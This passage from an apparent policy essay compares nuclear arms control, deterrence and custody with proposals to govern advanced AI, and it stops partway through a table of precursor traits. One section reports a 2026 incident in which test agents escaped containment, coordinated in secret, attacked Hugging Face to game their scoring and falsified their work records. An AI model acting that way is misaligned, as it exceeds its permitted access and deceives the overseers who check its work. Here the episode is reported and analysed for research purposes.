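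There is little evidence for or against President Donald Trump's claim that the 2025 attacks "obliterated" the Iranian programme, partly because the attacks ended the inspections. The strikes may well have destroyed equipment that Iran needed, but they also gave other governments a reason to fear that being open with inspectors could help an enemy choose its targets. The same fear made inspection hard to accept in 1946.

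Iran was also the main obstacle at the treaty's review conference, which members hold about every five years. The conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Negotiators had already removed much else from the text, including the concern about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

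The treaty's obligations remain in force without such a document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to disputes over a single regional issue and thinks the conferences should not focus on such issues. But the members without nuclear weapons have an older grievance. They have kept their side of the bargain for half a century, while the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and in some cases enlarging them.

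### From SALT to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of 1969 to 1972 produced the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A missile silo takes many months to build, and a submarine with missile tubes has to come into port. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

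| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers, frozen at about existing numbers | Satellites and other remote instruments | Expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | The same, with stricter rules against concealment | Never took effect; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
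| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors as well as satellites | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under its counting rules | Inspectors, exchanges of data and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | No inspections of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
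| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers in all | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data and satellites | Expired in 2026 |

Counting launchers left both sides free to add warheads, as they did with multiple-warhead missiles. SALT II dealt with this through a counting rule. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. The rule could overstate the real number, but each side could work out the count by watching the other's flight tests.

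Soviet leaders had refused on-site inspection since the Baruch Plan, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. START I built on that experience.

By the time of New START, inspectors could count the warheads on an individual missile. They arrived at a base at short notice, received a list of the missiles there with the number of warheads on each, and chose one to examine. The hosts covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said an object was non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten such visits in a year would have had about a 65% chance of finding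 at least one of those missiles.

Even New START left many warheads uncounted. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry, and did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons. Russia has many more of these short-range weapons than the United States.

### Why the stockpiles fell

The arsenals first grew and then shrank during the treaty era. The world total kept rising for 14 years after SALT I and peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Robichaud puts the combined American and Soviet total at the end of the Cold War at 57,000. All nine nuclear-armed states together now have about 12,200.

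None of the treaties in the table required either country to dismantle a warhead. They limited missiles and deployed weapons, and either country could store its surplus warheads. Some of the largest cuts came without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, with no inspections. The United States later bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for roughly 20,000 weapons, and sold it as fuel for power stations.

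The end of the Cold War therefore explains more of the fall in nuclear arsenals than the treaties do. Neither side needed so many weapons, and Russia could not afford them. But the treaties made the cuts easier to continue, because each government could see that the other was also reducing its forces. They also gave military planners a fairly reliable estimate of the other side's forces in the years ahead, so the planners had less reason to prepare for the worst.

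### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to keep to the treaty's limits, and in September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but President Trump made no commitment. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*).

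Trump wants any new agreement to include China, since its stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. China refuses to join because the American and Russian stockpiles are still several times larger. The Soviet Union avoided talks in 1967 for a similar reason, as it had fewer missiles than the United States. Russia says that if China takes part, Britain and France should too.

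Officials have been calling for talks since the treaty expired. The next day, the Kremlin said Russia and the United States both saw the need to start talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*). In late September, its spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

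On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. Trump said he hoped to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, and Xi called for every effort to prevent nuclear war, according to the Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). In a joint statement, the three leaders repeated the old formula that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks and prevent proliferation, but they set no limits and no date for talks. Trump later told Reuters that he loved the idea of limits but that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’* reported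 Putin as saying that the meeting had set no ambitious goals.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same declaration about nuclear war in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the INF Treaty and START I. But the five nuclear powers recognized by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the declaration alone is weak evidence of what will follow.

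Russian officials have since lowered expectations. The day after the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). On 5 December, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov doubted that reviving the old agreements would be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*.

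Smaller steps may be more realistic. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China gave the United States notice of Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious option is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, which China could accept without giving up any it already has. But without inspections, each country would have to guess how many warheads the others' missiles carried.

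### Why only nine states have the bomb

Forecasters in the 1960s tended to assume that states would build the bomb once they could. Denis Healey, later the British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. About two dozen states now have at least some of the necessary technology as a hedge, but only nine have nuclear weapons.

Cost does not explain much of this difference. Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb while they were poor, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to. West Germany and Japan could easily have afforded the bomb but never built it. Technical difficulty did help stop Libya, which bought enrichment equipment on the black market but never got a plant working, and gave up the programme in 2003.

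Protection by a superpower explains much better why the most capable candidates did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons and had a lot to lose by defying Washington. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon their weapons programmes. The Soviet Union restrained its own allies. But Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States, and neutral Sweden dropped its programme without a formal guarantee.

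It is harder to tell how much the treaty itself achieved. A state that has already decided against the bomb loses little by joining, so the treaty's membership of about 190 states does not show that it changed many minds. Argentina and Brazil, for example, joined in the 1990s, after ending the rivalry behind their nuclear programmes. But membership let such states prove their restraint to their neighbours, and the export controls that grew up around the treaty made secret programmes slower and more expensive.

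Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter even more than guarantees, controls or pressure. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined a treaty that keeps their region free of the weapons, but most of them would not want the weapons even without the norm. A better test is a country that feels threatened and doubts its ally, such as South Korea, where polls have repeatedly found majorities in favour of a national bomb.

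Luck also played a part. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors might have missed its secret programme for years, and Robichaud concedes that a state that cheated carefully and patiently would probably succeed. But even with somewhat worse luck, there would have been perhaps eleven or twelve nuclear-armed states, well short of the 15 to 25 that Kennedy warned of. Guarantees, pressure and controls seem to explain most of that gap, though luck may explain the exact number.

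An American security guarantee is partly a promise to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf. If disarmament led allies to think that the United States could no longer keep that promise, some might build their own. The arsenals that threaten civilisation have therefore also helped to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons.

### Why the arsenals are so hard to abolish

Nuclear weapons already existed, which helped negotiators. Inspectors could count silos, submarines and kilograms of plutonium. The same events had also frightened leaders. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Later negotiators could also reuse definitions and procedures that had worked in earlier treaties.

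But experience did not weaken the interests in keeping nuclear weapons. Laboratories, shipyards and missile bases employ many people, who have representatives in parliaments and allies in the armed forces. Governments have also built their security around the weapons, so giving them up means finding something else to rely on. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it’s very hard to not have them," Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting. Xi called at the meeting for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but China continues to build more of them.

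South Africa shows that a state can disarm when its reasons for having the bomb disappear. It dismantled its six weapons around 1990, as the war on its borders and white minority rule were ending. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s in exchange for aid and security assurances. Ukraine could not simply have used its warheads, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 still made the assurances look worthless, and other governments will probably remember that if they are offered a similar exchange.

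Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks failed over American plans for missile defence. In a 2017 vote, 122 states supported a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The last steps to zero would be the hardest to verify. Ten hidden warheads change almost nothing when each side has 1,550 deployed, but they could be decisive if everyone else has none. Inspectors would have to reconstruct decades of production from old records. If a country had made 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, a 1% error would leave enough unaccounted for to make 200 bombs. Even if the count were perfect, countries would still know how to make more weapons, and in a serious crisis each former nuclear power would have to wonder whether another had already started to rebuild.

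## Whether deterrence and secure custody would work for AI

Treaties are one restraint on nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation also discourages governments from using them, while guards, locks and procedures keep people from stealing them, firing them without permission or setting them off by accident. Some strategists hope that similar restraints could work for superintelligence, perhaps sooner than a treaty. But unlike a nuclear warhead, advanced AI can act without anyone using it, and a thief can copy it.

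### Deterring use and deterring construction

Nuclear deterrence influences the decision to use a finished weapon. The United States threatens to retaliate if Russia uses its thousands of warheads, not to attack Russia for having them. Russia can avoid retaliation indefinitely by not launching, and if it did launch, American submarines could still respond.

Building a superintelligence may itself be the dangerous act. A government that built one and kept control of it might be able to disarm its rivals, so a rival that waited to be attacked might be unable to retaliate. If the developers lost control, the system could cause harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. In both cases, a threat would have to deter developers from building the system.

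Threatening an AI system that is out of control might achieve nothing. The threat of retaliation deters leaders because they could lose their cities, their armies and their lives, but such a system might have copies in many countries and goals that do not depend on anything a missile could destroy. Threats could still influence the people who decide whether to build it. But developers who believe their system is safe will not hold back for fear of a disaster they do not expect.

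States have tried to stop enemies from building nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of the German programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The results are not very encouraging. The German programme was far behind for other reasons, and North Korea now has about 60 warheads. Germany and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have them.

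### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterring anyone from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

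The case for deterrence rests on the assumption that a state with sole control of superintelligence could soon dominate all the others. Its rivals could not trust its promises to use the system peacefully, so they would prefer to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start such a project. Sabotage would begin covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities, but the target could back down at each step.

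Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this plan with the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch | Gradual progress with no obvious point at which to act |
| Visibility | States can detect missiles in flight | Rivals may not know what a system can do |
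| A known attacker | Usually clear | AI could help disguise who was responsible |
| A response that works | Enough warheads survive and reach their targets | The developer may rebuild or move the work |
| A weapon that stays under control | Warheads cannot launch themselves | The system may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Governments know they would face retaliation | Governments have not adopted the rules of MAIM |

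Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM relies on disrupting a project early rather than retaliating after an attack. Destroying a project works even if nobody knows who did it, which answers the objection about identifying the attacker. But it makes the first two conditions more important, since a government that misjudged a rival's project would start a conflict by mistake.

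### Whether rivals could see, stop and recognise a dangerous project

Training the most capable AI systems requires data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, which helps foreign spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that a state cannot tell from chips and data centres alone how close a rival is to superintelligence. Nuclear inspectors know that about 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, but there is no such figure for compute.

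Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular. A government would need to detect a dangerous project before it could credibly threaten it, and it might need inspections to detect the project.

There is better evidence that data centres are vulnerable. In March 2026 Iranian attacks forced Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain offline and disrupted banking, payments and other services. According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. But shutting down a data centre is easier than ending an AI programme, because developers can restore a model from an earlier copy and continue training elsewhere. MIRI reports that in war games about superintelligence,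 the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued to advance at a slower pace.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as the threshold an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They expect the recursion to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. Some critics think it could take only days or weeks. MIRI also points out that AI already speeds up research and will do so more with each new model, so a developer could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

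Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, but a company could automate its research without any outsider knowing.

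### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not persuade a determined government to stop. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it destroyed. For example, a government that expects a 90% chance of rivals wrecking its project still has a 10% chance of success if it continues. If the project is wrecked, the government ends up roughly where stopping would have left it, apart from the money spent in the meantime.

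The threat therefore has to include some further penalty. MIRI notes that this could mean attacking targets unrelated to the project, which would make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful even if it only slowed a rival down or forced it to spend money on protection. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected a strong response.

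The country under attack could retaliate too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance in AI was less dangerous than nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

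Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Since the attacks of June 2025, inspectors have been unable to say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. Sabotaging a rival's AI project may likewise make the next stage of its work harder to see, which is a weakness in the plan.

MAIM probably describes a real temptation, since governments that believe a rival is close to superintelligence will not want to wait. The case that this temptation would produce a stable peace is much weaker. MIRI would set the threshold for action earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which rivals can observe more easily. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances in AI. That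 could reduce the pressure to strike first, but it would do little about a system that escaped its developers' control.

### Surety and the business of wide release

The American military calls its standard for nuclear custody "surety", meaning that weapons are "safe, secure, and under positive control." Armed forces guard them, and coded locks and two-person rules make unauthorised use difficult. The system has failed at times. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake, and for about a day and a half nobody noticed they were missing. But no one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon or exploded one without authority.

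In September 2026, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons asked in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, whether AI companies could meet the same standard. She points out that they make money by distributing their models quickly and widely, whereas nuclear-armed states keep their weapons to themselves. Companies have taken what she calls modest steps, such as giving Claude Mythos 5 first to trusted users so that they could repair security flaws. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they need the same level of surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts that this is possible.

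Gibbons also compares who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him or her, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that affects millions of people without a democratic mandate. This difference is less basic than the ease of copying a model, because each country could change it by law.

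Nuclear inspectors can detect a missing warhead by checking the inventory, but a similar check would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies.

Misuse of a released model also differs from unauthorised use of a bomb. The person who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack may be an ordinary paying customer, so the company has to judge each request instead of only controlling who has access. Withholding a model from the public solves part of this problem but gives up much of the income that pays for research.

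Secure custody can also conflict with deterrence by sabotage. Hiding and protecting nuclear submarines makes retaliation more certain, so good security generally supports nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, rivals must be able to spy on and damage an AI project. Better protection against thieves would make that harder, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could regard heavy protection as a serious escalation. A government might therefore have to choose between keeping a dangerous model from criminals and reassuring rivals that they could still disable the project.

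### The attack on Hugging Face

A warhead in storage does not try to get out, but in July 2026 AI agents made by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses. It then let outside researchers examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

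OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were mistakenly impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part because they thought it would help the group.

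The agents also cooperated in ways their developers had not planned. Some coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But they fell into conflicts and duplicated work, and during the period under investigation they never found a general way to fool the scoring system.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, but this did not deter them. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% falsified parts of them, apparently as small tests. Losing points in a test is very different from military retaliation, but the case shows that an AI system may respond to an expected penalty by hiding the offence.

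Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem. Cotra's personal view, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

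The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose custody of its agents for several days, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no sign that they wanted power or meant to harm people. They left a huge, readable record of their messages and reasoning, and Hugging Face was able to cut off their access. A more capable system might avoid leaving such a record and losing its access, or its developers might have learned by then how to train it better.

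OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on a limited set of questions, which left out those that matter most for such predictions, such as whether the agents would have done something much more harmful and how training had produced their behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, though the investigators said that any removal important to their conclusions was noted in the report. The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes.

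### Whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it stays under human control. A state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack depends on weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy, especially submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers. AI might combine data from many sensors to locate these weapons, help hackers disrupt the systems that transmit launch orders, or guide defences against the few missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

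An attacker would need almost perfect results to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, at least one submarine has a 65% chance of surviving, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If the enemy's chance of sinking each one rises to 99%, the chance that any survive falls to about 10%. The calculation is less reassuring if one breakthrough makes all the submarines visible at once, because their chances are no longer independent.

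Wildeford and Delaney expect that states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a second-strike capability. That seems likely against AI systems like today's, but nobody can test it against superintelligence. Fear could also do damage before AI is able to threaten those forces. A government that thought, even wrongly, that its submarines might soon be detectable could build more weapons or prepare to launch them sooner.

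AI could strengthen deterrence too. NTI (2025), a nuclear security non-profit, expects AI to create new ways for crises to escalate and new threats to the people who protect nuclear weapons, but also to make warning of attacks more reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests that AI could improve surety, planning and maintenance as long as people keep making the critical decisions. Better warning would be valuable because false alarms are among the more plausible ways an accidental war could start.

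The idea of a machine launching missiles on its own gets more attention than these possibilities. A study from King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fears of an autonomous launch distract researchers and officials from more realistic threats. The simulations are a good reason not to give a language model launch authority, but they do not measure the risk from systems that only advise people.

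AI can be dangerous even if it only advises commanders. Arms Control Today warns that it may leave them less time to think and give them a narrow list of options. People under stress also tend to trust a computer's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning partly because it made little sense to him. An officer used to a system that was nearly always right might not have questioned the warning.

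### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI, according to *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024).

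Both governments therefore gave up little by making the promise, much as with the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. It could still be useful if it reassured each government that the other would not automate its forces to gain a few minutes. But it is a political statement with no inspections. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) found that governments had no shared definition of human control. The term might mean that a leader weighs the evidence personally, or only that someone approves a plan that AI has prepared. An inspector could not easily tell which, because the difference lies in secret software and in how people behave during a crisis.

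Donald Trump and Xi went further at their Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, at least by the American account. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The 2024 statement remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons, and neither meeting produced a way to check compliance.

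Arms Control Today proposes a formal commitment by all the major nuclear powers and technical barriers in command systems to stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. It also recommends that states abandon plans for rapid nuclear retaliation. That last change might do the most to protect human control, because a leader who does not have to respond within minutes has time to question the machine's output.

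## Attempts to agree limits on advanced AI before superintelligence exists

American and Chinese leaders have so far promised only to keep people in control of certain military decisions. Companies remain free to make AI as capable as they can, and as of December 2026 no treaty limits that work. Campaigners, researchers and some legislators want governments to stop or slow development before anyone builds superintelligence. None of their proposals is in force, but several are specific enough to examine.

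### Proposals for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a short call to ban the development of superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI. They wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", wording that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted in a draft bill to halt the building of AI data centres. The signatories did not propose who should judge whether scientists agreed, or how to check that laboratories complied.

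The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 20 times that limit. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations, and inspectors would monitor them. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

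In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations.

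Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere. But the American pause would not depend on the success of those agreements. Critics can ask why a rival would follow, as they could with the 1949 proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the AI pause have a better answer than the bomb's opponents had, because if the main danger is loss of control, a country that stops first at least avoids causing the disaster itself, though it would still be exposed to one that started abroad.

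The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the British campaign group ControlAI supports a proposal to ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and is working with legislators in other countries.

### Pacing development and an atomic agency for AI

Some people in the industry want to control the speed of AI development without permanently ruling out superintelligence. In July 2026 more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned of a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) takes the quotation from Sanders, who was apparently referring to that month's statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The warning has some credibility because the signatories work for the companies a slowdown would restrain. They may also see a problem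 that no company can solve alone, because a company that slows down by itself loses customers and staff to its rivals.

A pause is easier to accept than a permanent ban because governments can lift it, but they have to agree in advance on what would justify lifting it. If the condition is a set of written rules, a government can meet it in a year or two whether or not anyone has learned to control a superintelligence, but a pause that requires proof of safety may never end.

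Other proposals would have an international agency monitor AI projects. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence projects above some level of capability or compute would eventually need oversight from something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect and test systems. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied the IAEA and four other security arrangements to see what an AI agreement could borrow. The IAEA's board has 35 members, and 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. A similar board for AI could guarantee seats to the leading AI powers while also representing other regions. The IAEA also helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI agency could offer access to safe AI systems to states that accept inspections.

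The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or authorise force. This is a serious weakness in the model for AI, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto Security Council action. An AI agency could still warn the rest of the world about violations by either country, but the council could enforce the rules only against weaker states.

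The treaties on American and Russian long-range missiles may be a closer model for an agreement between two rivals. Each country inspected the other and took complaints to a joint commission that decided by consensus. Such a commission works only as long as both governments want it to. The START I commission resolved disputes, but Russia stopped attending the New START commission after October 2021.

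The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly kept developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets. AI companies would probably object to inspections for the same reason, since their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

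A few researchers propose going beyond inspection and moving the most dangerous research into a single international project, much as the Baruch Plan would have done with atomic energy. That would remove the need to compare rival projects, but states would have to trust whoever ran the shared one.

### Defining superintelligence by its precursors

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it before it exists. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. If the bill had been law with that wording, prosecutors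 might have argued that Astra was illegal. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" people across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The narrower definition is still hard to apply. AI systems surpass nearly everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so whether a system meets the definition depends on how a court divides human ability into domains and whether it compares the system with an average person or an expert. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, but nobody can fully test that ability safely.

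The sponsors therefore added a ban on AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first of the six characteristics, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The table lists five of the six, including this one.

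| Precursor trait | Why it is hard to apply |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | AI already does some of this work, and "greatly" has no number attached |
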